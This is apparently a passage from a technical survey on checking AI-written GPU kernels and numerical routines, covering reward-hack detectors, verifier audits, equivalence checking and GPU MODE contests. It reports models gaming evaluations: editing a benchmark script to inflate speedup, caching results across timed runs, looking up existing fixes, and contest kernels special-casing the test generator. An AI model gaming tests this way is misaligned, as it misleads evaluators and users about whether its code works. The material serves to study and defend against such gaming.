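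False accusations of cheating can also keep out honest improvements. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes an entry to METR's public challenge to write a fast kernel, where Claude reviews each submission. The programmer added `num_stages=2`, an ordinary setting that lets a kernel fetch data while it is still calculating. In its review, Claude called the code legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system still flagged the entry and kept it off the leaderboard. Since the written review was right, the fault may lie in the step that turns it into a verdict. This is only one case, but it shows why a detector should record its reasons so that a person can check them.

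Some disagreements are about what counts as a hack. On GSO, GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by replacing the calculation with a table of results for all 65,536 possible inputs. GSO's developers still class the patch as gaming, because it speeds up only the default case that some tests use and replaces NumPy's built-in function with a Python wrapper. Gabor and colleagues point out that calculating results in advance is an ordinary optimization that can look like hard-coding. More votes from the judge can't settle such a case, so the rubric has to define which shortcuts are acceptable.

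### A judge inside the search loop

GSO's detector judges finished patches, while Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), judges candidates during the search. Vesper looks for ways to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps to maximize the sum of their radii. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not build later candidates on any that this agent flags as exploits.

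With GPT-5.2-Codex, the judge flagged 7.8% of candidates, or 16.6% when the search agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. With the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, it flagged none. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more often, but their evidence comes from one task and two runs of each setup, and they did not measure the judge's accuracy. Other results are mixed. Rogero cites two studies that found that more capable models hack more, though each found an exception for one developer's models, and a third that found the opposite.

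Without the judge, GPT-5.2-Codex reached scores above 10 billion, which simple geometry rules out. The circles do not overlap, so their total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, is at most 1. For 26 numbers with a fixed sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when all of them are equal. This gives:

sum of the radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3. Without the judge, the best remaining score was 2.636, with or without the database. With the judge, the best scores were 2.636 without the database and 2.631 with it. The judge therefore used part of the computing budget without improving the final result. The smaller model produced no detected hacks, and its scores were slightly lower with the judge than without it.

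This task hardly needs a judge, because a program can check any proposed packing exactly, however strange the code that produced it. The program only has to confirm that each circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs of circles overlap.

A judge that makes occasional mistakes is also poor protection in a long search. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are hacks and the judge misses a sixth of them, about 17 hacks enter the database. If hacks score higher than legitimate programs, one of them will probably rank first. The search also favours the kinds of hacks the judge misses, since it can build only on those. METR warns of a similar effect when developers train a model to avoid being flagged by a monitor. It suggests using the monitor to find hacks and then fixing the scoring function.

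### When a better test is enough

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a model that had to make a matrix multiplication program four times faster. The model instead edited the benchmark script, cutting the number of timed runs from 10 to 2 and adding 50 milliseconds to the original program's time. The script reported a speedup of 5.1 times, of which the paper attributes 4.7 to the edits. An evaluator that uses its own protected copy of the script would prevent this without anyone reading the patch.

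*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that repairing the evaluator can work better than judging its output. The paper tested agents on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a set of 100 tasks similar to GSO's. The SWE-fficiency-Lite script timed the same calculation repeatedly in a loop. An agent that received only these timings as feedback matched the expert on 62% of the tasks. GSO's detection method flagged 18 of the agent's patches, which reduced the score to 44%. Fourteen of those patches stored results or other information from one run and reused it in later ones.

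Deng and colleagues then repeated the experiment but timed only the first run, which removed the agent's incentive to store answers. The number of hacks fell from 18 to 3, while the score without hacks hardly changed, at 46%.

A better timer would not catch every hack. One patch made xarray print large arrays faster by formatting only the first and last rows. It did this only for very large arrays like the one in the speed test, so the patch still passed the library's own tests, which used smaller arrays. Someone reading the patch can see that it leaves out rows without having to guess the size at which it starts to do so. A correctness test on a large array would then confirm the problem.

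Reading can also show how a model obtained a correct answer, which no test of the output can. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) used an agent to audit Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs. The audit found that in 63% of the model's successful attempts, it had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. The model's scores dropped sharply when the evaluators closed off the project history and restricted internet access, which supports the finding without relying on the agent's judgement.

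Judges that look for hacks change results even on benchmarks with hidden tests. With GPT-5.1, Deng and colleagues' full system matched the expert on 45 of GSO's 102 tasks, or 40 after they removed detected hacks. For Kimi-K2, an open-weight model running in a standard coding agent, removing detected hacks cut the number of matches from 10 to 4. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged patch by hand, but they caution that the detector may miss subtle exploits or reject legitimate shortcuts.

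*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) screened kernels with runtime checks and a model that reads the code, and rejected 14.5% of submissions. The most common hack was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used stricter checks before applying judges. It compared kernels with a faster PyTorch baseline and tested them on hidden inputs from four distributions. Two judges then read the 453 kernels that passed and still showed a speedup, and the audit confirmed six hacks (1.3%). An expert could examine six kernels closely, but there may be other hacks that both judges missed.

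## Machine-written GPU kernels that passed their tests and were wrong

Even a kernel that takes no shortcuts can match the reference in every test and still fail on inputs or array sizes that nobody tried. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, looked for such errors in 2,638 kernels that another group's pipeline had accepted. They found that 39.5% failed in ways that would count as errors at any tolerance. How alarming that figure is depends largely on one kind of defect.

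### What the usual test misses

The usual test compares the kernel's output with the PyTorch reference's on a few random inputs that all have the same fixed array dimensions. The original version of KernelBench uses five inputs, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *KernelMutate* that a few such comparisons may not check other requirements a replacement kernel must meet.

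A kernel has to work on input shapes other than the ones tested. One that processes columns in blocks of 128 and ignores any left over is correct for 4,096 columns but wrong for 4,100, and it passes if the test always uses 4,096.

Tests can also miss errors caused by low precision. The standard 16-bit floating-point format has 11 significant binary digits, so just above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. A kernel that adds up 4,096 ones in this format gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down, but a test with 1,000 ones gives the right answer. A kernel can avoid the problem by keeping a 32-bit running total even when its inputs have 16 bits.

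Random inputs also almost never contain infinities or NaNs. A NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. Most operations on a NaN return another NaN, so the error stays visible in the final output. But a programmer can write ReLU in CUDA as `fmaxf(x, 0)`, which returns the larger of x and 0. This matches PyTorch's ReLU on every ordinary number, but when x is NaN, it returns 0 while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

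### The twelve gates

Shah and Shrestha's verifier runs up to twelve tests, called gates, on each kernel. The table shows how many accepted kernels failed each gate. Each percentage is out of the kernels to which that gate applied.

| What the kernel must do | Comparison | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaNs and infinities where the reference does | Exact | 868 (34.2%) |
| Give correct values on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | Tolerance | 608 (23.6%) |
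| Work at other shapes | Tolerance | 420 (18.1%) |
| Keep a 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | Tolerance | 352 (13.8%) |
| Keep reordered sums within a rounding bound | Tolerance | 351 (13.7%) |
| Work in 32-bit and two 16-bit formats | Tolerance | 287 (11.3%) |
| Treat the tiniest numbers as the reference does | Exact | 238 (9.3%) |
| Survive an input designed to expose a bad order of summation | Loose tolerance | 136 (5.3%) |
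| Return identical bytes in five runs | Exact | 126 (4.9%) |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | Yes or no | 45 (1.8%) |
| Give correct gradients | Tolerance | Not applicable |
| Fit within the hardware's limits | Yes or no | Not applicable |

The last two gates had nothing to check in this collection because the kernels do not compute gradients and came without data on their hardware use.

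For the first gate, the verifier puts NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input. The kernel's output must contain NaNs and infinities at the same positions as the reference output, with the same signs. The repeat gate compares the outputs of five runs byte by byte. A related check catches kernels that return the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrites the first result.

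The third exact gate concerns subnormals, the tiniest numbers a format can represent. Many production kernels deliberately replace them with zero to save time. Because this is a common convention, Shah and Shrestha left the gate out of their 39.5% figure. Including it would have raised the figure to 43.7%.

### Deriving a tolerance

For sums, Shah and Shrestha derive the tolerance from the way rounding errors accumulate:

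absolute tolerance ≈ 4 × ε × √N × scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, N is the number of terms, and the scale is the size of the values. Each addition introduces a small rounding error. The total error would grow in proportion to N if all the errors had the same sign, but it grows only in proportion to √N if their signs are random, because most of them cancel.

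For 4,096 values of about 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the tolerance is 4 × 0.00000012 × 64, or about 0.00003. KernelBench's absolute tolerance of 0.01 is more than 300 times as large.

The √N rule describes typical errors, so a correct kernel could exceed it on an unlucky input. To see how likely that is to matter, Shah and Shrestha compared the threshold with measured errors. The threshold, 3.1 × 10^-5, is about 110 times the relative error of an operation known to be correct (2.9 × 10^-7) and a 76th of the smallest error from a wrong version (2.4 × 10^-3). The formula has no term for the condition number, so it would not suit problems such as solving an ill-conditioned system of equations.

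Another way to set the tolerance is to measure how much correct kernels differ from the reference. Shah and Shrestha describe a method by Sarkar that sets it at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those differences. This raised the detection rate for deliberately broken kernels from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct kernels, while the earlier tolerance had rejected none. No tolerance can catch a missing NaN or a reused block of memory, so Shah and Shrestha base their main claim on the exact checks.

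Researchers are still studying how to choose the tolerance. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice affects benchmarks and kernel-writing agents.

### What the audit found

The kernels came from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of 8,920 examples for training models to write kernels. Each example ends in a kernel written in Triton, a GPU programming language, that replaces a PyTorch module. Shah and Shrestha started with the 3,134 kernels in seven classes of operation, including matrix products, softmax and convolutions. They kept the 2,970 with a recorded speedup, then dropped 51 that had no floating-point input to vary and 281 that failed because of the testing software or the compiler.

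The collection does not record correctness separately, so "accepted" means only that the original pipeline recorded a speedup. Shah and Shrestha therefore ran their own copy of KernelBench's test on the remaining 2,638 kernels, and it accepted 2,472 (93.7%).

Their verifier found at least one violation in 62.1% of the 2,638 kernels. In 1,043 kernels (39.5% of the total), at least one failure involved no tolerance. Of these, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference returned a NaN or an infinity, 126 produced output that changed between runs, 25 reused output memory, 16 caused GPU errors during testing, and 62 failed to run at all. These counts overlap because some kernels had more than one defect.

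A matrix-product kernel with a recorded speedup of 4.04 times passed KernelBench's test even though it returned the same memory block on every call. Reusing the block made the kernel fast, but a second call would overwrite the first result. Another kernel, for RMS normalization, also passed but returned NaN for an ordinary input of one million.

Without the NaN and infinity gate, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. The share with any violation falls much less, from 62.1% to 42.9%. The headline figure therefore depends on whether a kernel that hides a NaN counts as broken.

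Shah and Shrestha argue that a kernel that hides NaNs is incorrect, because it is meant to replace a particular PyTorch module and behaves differently from it. Hiding a NaN can also turn a visible failure into corrupted data. In their own work, two bugs produced NaNs, one of them around step 250 of a training run. They noticed both because their kernels passed the NaNs on.

But the models may never have been asked to write kernels that handle anything except ordinary numbers, and a user whose inputs are always finite might see no difference. For that user, 8.7% is a better estimate than 39.5% of the share of kernels that are unusable. Even some of those 229 kernels may be acceptable, because when many GPU threads add to one total in whatever order they finish, the last digits can change from run to run without any programming error. Some of PyTorch's own operations behave this way.

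### Is the verifier simply too strict?

Shah and Shrestha ran their verifier on 213 kernels from Sakana's archive that Sakana's own test had marked correct, and every one failed. This result largely reflects the verifier's strictness, since most of the failures came from the precision gates and the kernels handle only 32-bit numbers by design. Leaving precision aside, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed, 37 of them at other shapes. Only one returned wrong values on the varied inputs.

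Shah and Shrestha's main defence is a positive control, a test on kernels they had independent reasons to trust. They ran seven of their own kernels through the gates used in the audit, and all seven passed every gate that applied. They had used six of these kernels to set the tolerances, so only the seventh was an independent check on those settings. It computes gradients for a family of sequence models. They had already compared it with a separate 64-bit calculation, and its largest relative error in the main tests was about 0.3%.

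The control also showed that one of their kernels failed to check that two input dimensions matched. They added the check to both the kernel and its reference. After that, the shape gate applied to only one of the seven kernels, so the control provides little evidence about false alarms from that gate.

Seven kernels are also too few to measure the verifier's false-alarm rate. If it wrongly rejected a third of correct kernels, all seven would still pass about 6% of the time. Shah and Shrestha wrote both the kernels and the verifier, so the kernels may follow conventions that other programmers do not.

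They also examined by hand a sample of 31 kernels that KernelBench's test had accepted and their verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to have real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance. They discarded the other 7 as out of scope. They chose the sample to cover every type of failure and drew it before applying all their filters, so 7 out of 31 is not an estimate of the audit's error rate. But the sample does show that a kernel the verifier rejects is not always defective.

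KernelBench's test accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. A stricter version of the same test would disagree with the original in only one direction, because any kernel that passed it would also pass the original. Shah and Shrestha are therefore mistaken when they say that a merely stricter test would disagree in both directions.

Changing KernelBench's tolerance gives better evidence. With a limit of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, a hundredth of the original, KernelBench's test still accepted 1,263 kernels that the verifier rejected, compared with 1,487 at the original limit. Of those 1,487 kernels, 958 had failed an exact check. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from properties that the usual test does not check.

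### A tolerance larger than the answers

A loose tolerance can still let through a kernel whose output is meaningless. In January 2026 an AI agent built by the start-up Wafer wrote a kernel that appeared to be 104.89 times faster than PyTorch. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) explains how it passed. The kernel combined a linear layer, dropout (which sets random values to zero during training) and softmax over 16,384 classes.

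Softmax outputs add up to 1, so the average output here is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. The test used absolute and relative tolerances of 0.001. For an average output, it therefore accepted any error up to:

0.001 + 0.001 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.001

This is about 16 times the correct answer, so even a kernel that returned only zeros could pass.

Shah and Shrestha's formula gives a much smaller limit. For 16,384 terms, 4 × ε × √N is about 0.00006. Multiplying this by a typical output of 0.00006 gives a tolerance of about 4 × 10^-9, more than 200,000 times smaller than the one in the test.

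Wafer's kernel returned nearly uniform garbage because it needed more fast shared memory than the 65,536 bytes its AMD graphics processor allows each group of threads. The kernel's main array held 16,384 numbers of 4 bytes each, which filled that space exactly. Two small arrays, for finding the maximum and the sum, needed another 256 bytes. The older version of AMD's software launched the kernel anyway, and the kernel read and wrote uninitialized memory when it used the two small arrays.

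Wafer first became suspicious because the kernel finished in 0.020 milliseconds. The linear layer alone needs about 34 billion multiplications, which implies a rate more than ten times the chip's peak for 32-bit numbers. The kernel still passed a manual retest with Wafer's existing checks. It crashed at once under a newer version of AMD's software, because that version checks the memory request before launching a kernel.

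Wafer then added a determinism check, which runs the kernel several times with the same input and random seed and requires every bit of the output to match. Since the contents of the stray memory change between runs, this check rejects the kernel even under the older software. Wafer's evaluator already ran each kernel several times to check the timing but discarded the outputs, so the new check needed few extra runs.

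A determinism check cannot catch a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as one that always returns zeros. It can also miss rare errors, such as those caused by a data race, where two threads use the same memory at the same time and the result depends on which one accesses it first. If a race changes the output in one run out of 1,000, five runs have about a 0.5% chance of revealing it.

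### Kernels inside complete models

SOL-ExecBench, Nvidia's benchmark of 235 tasks drawn from production models, runs each kernel in a separate process, clears the GPU's cache between runs and times work on every stream. According to doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), most of the engineering in its test program protects the timing against reward hacking. doubleAI, which makes the kernel-writing system WarpSpeed, also reports finding reward hacks among the kernels of a competitor, Cursor. Accurate timing doesn't show whether a kernel works as part of a complete model.

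Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FASTKERNELS*, a benchmark of 384 tasks from 47 model designs. They scored five AI agents on 11 of these models, whose operations and layers make up 133 of the tasks. They put the agents' fastest correct kernels into the complete models and ran them on real requests alongside the kernels that production software uses.

Complete models also need a tolerance, because two correct runs can produce different text if the software is recompiled between them. Oliaro and colleagues recompiled each unmodified model from scratch, ran it again, and measured how much its output changed. They set the tolerance at the 95th percentile of these differences, with a small minimum, and counted a new kernel as indistinguishable from the original if its difference was below that. For language models, they gave both versions the same text and compared the most likely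 next word at each position, so that one early difference would not change everything after it.

Only 20% of the sets of winning kernels ran correctly without changes. Of the whole-layer kernels that passed on their own, 37% broke when the researchers also switched on the same agent's kernels for the smaller operations inside those layers.

The speedups also shrank. The agents averaged speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on separate kernels, but none achieved more than 1.25 times on complete models. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If an operation takes 20% of a model's running time and becomes 6.6 times faster, the total time falls only to 83% of the original, a speedup of 1.2 times.

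The agents also ranked differently on complete models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, matched or beat an agent called KDA at every level of the separate tests, but KDA's overall score on complete models was three times Claude Code's. That score combines speed, correctness and the share of models that ran successfully.

These tests cover only models in use. During training, an error in a kernel can change the model's weights and affect every later step, so kernels that pass these tests would still need a separate check before use in training.

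### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

A formal equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs give the same output for every valid input. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, the first such checker for GPU kernels. Volta has verified matrix products, convolutions and several forms of attention, the operation language models use to relate words to one another. The final comparison took less than three minutes on every benchmark.

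Volta runs each kernel with symbols in place of numbers. It follows one thread until that thread reaches a barrier, a point where threads must wait for one another, and then moves to the next thread. It records which memory locations each thread reads and writes. If one thread writes to a location that another uses before the next barrier, Volta reports a race. If all the threads are waiting and none can continue, it reports a deadlock.

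GPU threads can run in a vast number of orders, but Volta needs to try only one. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if this order produces no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formula. Volta can therefore find a race that would appear in only one run in 1,000, or only on different hardware.

The result is one formula per output value for each kernel. Volta then uses algebra to decide whether the formulas match. Driscoll and colleagues illustrate this with two ways of computing softmax. The direct method divides each exponential by the sum of all of them:

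yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The version in FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels, first subtracts the largest input, M:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ − M) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − M)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so Volta proves them equivalent.

The proof applies to exact real numbers, not to floating-point arithmetic. If all four inputs are 100, each output should be 0.25. The direct method computes e^100, which is about 2.7 × 10^43. That is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so it becomes infinity, and the method divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. The version that subtracts 100 first returns 0.25. A model could replace the stable version with the unstable one, and the proof of equivalence would still be valid. The two variance formulas from the first section are also equivalent in exact arithmetic.

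Equivalence checking can therefore miss the most common defect in Shah and Shrestha's audit. Real numbers don't include NaN, so a ReLU that hides a NaN has the same formula as one that passes it on. A running total also has the same formula whether the kernel stores it in 16 bits or 32. A kernel that has been proved equivalent still needs tests with special values and low-precision inputs.

Volta also handles only kernels whose array sizes, thread counts and memory addresses are known in advance. A proof for 4,096 columns does not cover 4,100, so each size needs its own proof. Driscoll and colleagues argue that fast machine-learning kernels usually meet these conditions, because programmers already write such kernels for particular sizes. Volta stops with an error if a kernel does not meet the conditions.

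It does not support kernels in which some threads load data while others calculate, signalling to each other without a shared barrier. This probably excludes some of the fastest kernels for recent GPUs. It also cannot compare kernels that divide the work between groups of threads in different ways.

Demand for such tools is likely to grow because, as Vu and Tan (2026) note in *Racer*, developers keep rewriting the same operations for each new GPU generation, number format and kernel language. Their system also uses symbolic equivalence checking to find bugs in these kernels.

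## A contest to speed up QR factorization and eigenvalue routines

An evaluator can check some matrix routines without a reference implementation, because a correct result must satisfy known equations. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, held four public contests for such routines on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU. Two were for QR factorization, one for Cholesky factorization, and one for eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The organizers invited entries from "you and your agents", and several entrants let a coding agent write, submit and revise kernels in a loop. One agent-built entry finished fifth in the Cholesky contest after more than 500 submissions, with a speedup of 9.55 times, according to the newsletter *Coding Agents Won a GPU Contest* (2026).

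GPU MODE runs its contests on a platform described in *KernelBot* (Zhang, Sirovatka and colleagues, 2025) and publishes the submissions afterwards, so outsiders can test the winning code. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the five best entries of the second QR contest. The winner ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls Nvidia's QR routine through PyTorch. All five entries had passed every accuracy test in the contest but failed on new matrices from the contest's own generator.

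### What the checker tested

A QR factorization expresses a matrix A as a product QR. Q is orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The factorization's many uses include fitting models to data by least squares.

A checker has to test both that QR equals A and that Q is orthogonal. A kernel that returned Q = A and R = I, the identity matrix, would make the residual A − QR zero without factoring A, but Q would not be orthogonal. A kernel that returned Q = I and the upper triangle of A as R would have an orthogonal Q but the wrong product.

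The contest required every returned number to be finite and set two limits for a matrix with n rows and columns:

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20 n ε ‖A‖₁

‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100 n ε

Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, ε is 2^-23 (about 1.2 × 10^-7), and ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values. The first limit applies to QᵀA − R. When Q is orthogonal, this is the residual A − QR multiplied by Qᵀ, which doesn't change the lengths of vectors.

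These limits don't depend on the condition number, whereas the acceptable error of a computed variance does. The residual is a backward error, and a backward stable algorithm keeps it small on every input. A checker can therefore apply the same limits to easy and difficult matrices of the same size.

For n = 512, the limits are about 0.0012 and 0.006. Rounding a number to the standard 16-bit format causes a relative error of at most 0.0005, so a kernel has some room to use 16-bit arithmetic, which the rules allowed. The checker then tested the final factors against the 32-bit limits.

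Each entry in the second contest had to pass 22 test cases. The evaluator then timed it on 12 further cases and checked those results too. The matrices had from 32 to 4,096 rows, and most cases contained many matrices to factor at once. Some matrices were rank-deficient, meaning that at least one column is a combination of the others, and some were very close to being rank-deficient. The score was the geometric mean of the running times.

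### Why the tests need ill-conditioned matrices

Cholesky QR suits GPUs because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which they do very quickly. It forms AᵀA, uses Cholesky factorization to find an upper triangular R with RᵀR = AᵀA, and then calculates Q = AR⁻¹. This gives a correct QR factorization in exact arithmetic whenever the columns of A are independent, but it can fail badly in floating-point arithmetic because the condition number of AᵀA is the square of that of A.

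A 3×2 matrix A is enough to show the failure. Let its rows be (1, 1), (e, 0) and (0, e), with e = 0.0001. The two columns are almost the same but independent. AᵀA is a 2×2 matrix with 1 + e² in both diagonal positions and 1 in the other two.

1 + e² rounds to 1 because e² is 0.00000001 and the 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. All four entries of the computed AᵀA are then 1, so the matrix is singular and the difference between A's two columns is lost. The last diagonal entry of R should be about 0.00014, but the Cholesky step computes it as √(1 − 1) = 0. Calculating Q then requires dividing by zero, which fills its second column with infinities and a NaN.

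The condition number of A is about √2/e, or 14,000, which 32-bit arithmetic can handle. Its square is about 200 million, well above 1/u (about 17 million). As a rough rule, Cholesky QR in 32-bit arithmetic needs a condition number well below 4,000, the square root of 1/u.

Householder QR never forms AᵀA. It turns A into R with a series of reflections, each of which replaces everything below the diagonal in one column with zeros. A reflection preserves length, so it can send the column (12, 6, −4), which has length 14, to (−14, 0, 0). To find the mirror, the algorithm subtracts the target from the column, which gives a vector v perpendicular to the mirror. It then reflects every column x by the formula:

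x − 2 (v·x / v·v) v

In the 3×2 example, the first column is (1, e, 0). Its length rounds to 1, so the target is (−1, 0, 0) and v is (2, e, 0). In 32-bit arithmetic, v·v rounds to 4 and v·x is 2 for both columns, so the algorithm subtracts v once from each. The first column becomes (−1, 0, 0) and the second becomes (−1, −e, e).

The next reflection works on the last two entries of the second column, −e and e. Their length is e√2, or about 0.00014, which is the correct last diagonal entry of R apart from its sign. Householder QR also rounds 1 + e² to 1 when it calculates a length, but it keeps the small entries in the matrix as separate numbers, so it never has to recover e² by subtracting the 1.

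Numerical analysts trust Householder QR because it is stable. *2025-10-01 QR Retrospective* (2025), a university course notebook, presents it as backward stable and as the fix for the loss of orthogonality in simpler methods. A test that used only well-conditioned matrices would accept both Householder QR and Cholesky QR, and would rank Cholesky QR higher because it is faster.

The contest also required the output in Householder form. A kernel had to return the vectors v and one scaling factor for each, and the checker rebuilt Q from them. This makes Cholesky QR less convenient but doesn't exclude it, because a program can compute suitable reflections from a finished Q.

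### An entry with 1,500 submissions

Sankalp's *Auto-research with codex* (2026) describes an entry that finished 12th of 183. The entrant knew the basics of GPU programming but had never done it professionally, and started by learning what a QR factorization is. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote the kernels. It could test, time and submit them from the command line, and the evaluator returned a time for each matrix size.

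Over 14 days the entrant made more than 1,500 submissions. At one point Codex worked towards a single goal for over a day. The entrant otherwise gave it new directions every two or three hours and sometimes left it to run overnight. The geometric mean fell from about 419,000 microseconds to 1,805:

| Change | Time afterwards (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's routine at every size (baseline) | about 419,000 |
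| Blocked Householder QR for 512 rows | 108,800 |
| Blocked method at every size | 10,200 |
| Custom kernels for the narrow column blocks | 4,300 |
| Cholesky QR for 4,096 rows | 4,000 |
| Recorded GPU commands, replayed as a group | 3,400 |
| Fewer copies and temporary arrays | 2,750 |
| Smaller column blocks and shortcuts near the end | 2,500 |
| Separate kernels for fixed sizes | 2,000 |
| Larger combined blocks and a custom Cholesky step | 1,805 |

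Most of the gain came from a well-known algorithm, blocked Householder QR. In ordinary Householder QR, each reflection depends on the result of the one before, so the GPU must process the columns in order. The blocked method goes column by column only within a narrow block of, say, 32 or 64 columns. It then combines the block's reflections and applies them to the rest of the matrix in three large matrix multiplications. Using this method at every matrix size made the entry about 41 times as fast as the baseline, and all later changes together multiplied its speed by less than 6.

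The later gains were harder to find. Codex tended to make small variations on its best kernel, and a new design usually scored worse at first, so the search discarded it. The entrant eventually told Codex to keep three to five designs and develop each before choosing among them. Codex was also told to ask a Claude model for ideas when it was stuck.

The reported 232-fold speedup is hard to reconcile with the audit. If the winner was 107 times as fast as the baseline, a slower entry timed in the same way cannot be 232 times as fast. The entrant calls the 419,000 figure "rough", so the two accounts probably use different measurements of the baseline. The drop from 108,800 to 1,805 microseconds, a factor of 60, is better documented and comes from the entrant's tracked submissions.

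A score like this also shows little about accuracy beyond the tests. The entrant repeatedly asked Codex which numerical tricks would "exploit the precision slack", meaning the gap between the error of a careful algorithm and the error that the checker accepted. A search that rewards only speed is likely to use up that gap. A kernel whose error is just within the limits on the contest's matrices may exceed them on others.

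The Cholesky route for 4,096 rows may also be a weak point. It passed the contest's tests at that size, but whether it is safe in general depends on how the kernel handles matrices with larger condition numbers than those tested.

### The leading entries on new matrices

Fountoulakis and colleagues changed only the inputs in their audit, keeping the same kernels, checker, limits and GPU model. They used the organizers' generator, which produces ten families of matrices. With five conditioning settings and three random seeds for each size, it gave 1,050 test cases with 945 distinct inputs. The audit covered the five entries, the baseline and a deliberately crude version of the baseline that first rounds the input to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits.

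| Entry | Failures in 1,050 cases | Families with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 155 (14.8%) | 9 of 10 |
| 2nd | 46 (4.4%) | 2 of 10 |
| 3rd | 327 (31.1%) | 9 of 10 |
| 4th | 3 (0.3%) | 1 of 10 |
| 5th | 357 (34.0%) | 10 of 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Baseline with rounded input | 619 (59.0%) | 10 of 10 |

The baseline, an existing routine, met the same limits on all the new matrices, so they were not unreasonably hard. The contest's tests also had some value, since the crude version failed 8 of the 12 scored cases and could never have reached the leaderboard.

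The kernels failed in different ways. The winner returned factors containing infinities or NaNs on every rank-deficient matrix with 32, 176 or 352 rows. The runner-up failed only on matrices whose rows had very different scales and on batches that mixed several kinds of conditioning. The fourth-ranked kernel used its own fast methods on some inputs and a standard routine on others. Its three failures came from the fast methods, and all the outputs identified as coming from the standard routine passed.

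The weaker kernels probably didn't pass the contest's tests by chance. If the contest's 34 cases had been a random sample of the audit's, a kernel that fails 34% of the audit's cases would have passed all 34 less than once in a million tries. The contest's cases were not a random sample and may have been easier on average, but entrants also had weeks of feedback on them. The fifth-ranked entrant, who was new to QR, reported nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days.

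The code shows that some entries were adapted to the tests. Four of the five check whether their input looks like one of the generator's constructions and run a special routine if it does. One of them checks only four matrices in a batch of matrices with 1,024 rows each. If those four match the generator's nearly rank-deficient type, it factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

Special routines can be legitimate. Numerical libraries often use a faster method for matrices with a useful structure, such as diagonal matrices, which need almost no work. This is safe if the program confirms that every matrix has the structure the method relies on. Checking four matrices can't confirm that for a whole batch, except in a contest where the generator always fills such a batch with the same type.

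Passing all 1,050 cases is also limited evidence of reliability. A kernel that fails as often as the fourth-ranked one, which had three failures, would pass every case in a fresh audit of the same size about 5% of the time. There is more reason to trust the baseline, because Householder QR also has a proven error bound.

Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* to explain why they designed accuracy tests that are hard to game. They describe an open contest, hosted by a software company, for the fastest batched QR on a GPU. The contest drew 15,000 submissions, many of them faster than Nvidia's best implementation, and its tests were meant to rule out less accurate methods such as Cholesky QR. They don't name the contest, but their description fits the one GPU MODE ran with the company Core Automation.

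The company invited the programmers of the fastest entries to an event. One declined, saying he had read neither the problem's specification nor the code his language model had written. The next day, several of Demmel's collaborators reported that they had run some of the leading entries on matrix sizes missing from the test code, and that the programs had crashed.

The report of the crashes is second-hand and gives no counts, so it is much weaker evidence than the audit, which others can replay. It also points to a different problem, because a user notices a crash immediately, and a kernel that supports only a few sizes can still be useful if its documentation states this limit. The audit's failures occurred on types of matrix that the kernels were supposed to handle. A user would have to calculate the residuals to notice them, except where the output contained infinities or NaNs.

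MLSys' *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, the abstract of a conference talk on the work of GPU MODE, which runs these contests, states that very few AI-generated kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision.

### An eigenvalue routine that finished before the timer started

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In the eigenvalue contest, a kernel received batches of symmetric matrices and had to return all the eigenvectors as the columns of Q, with the eigenvalues in a sorted list L. The checker tested three equations in 64-bit arithmetic:

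AQ = Q diag(L), A = Q diag(L) Qᵀ and QᵀQ = I

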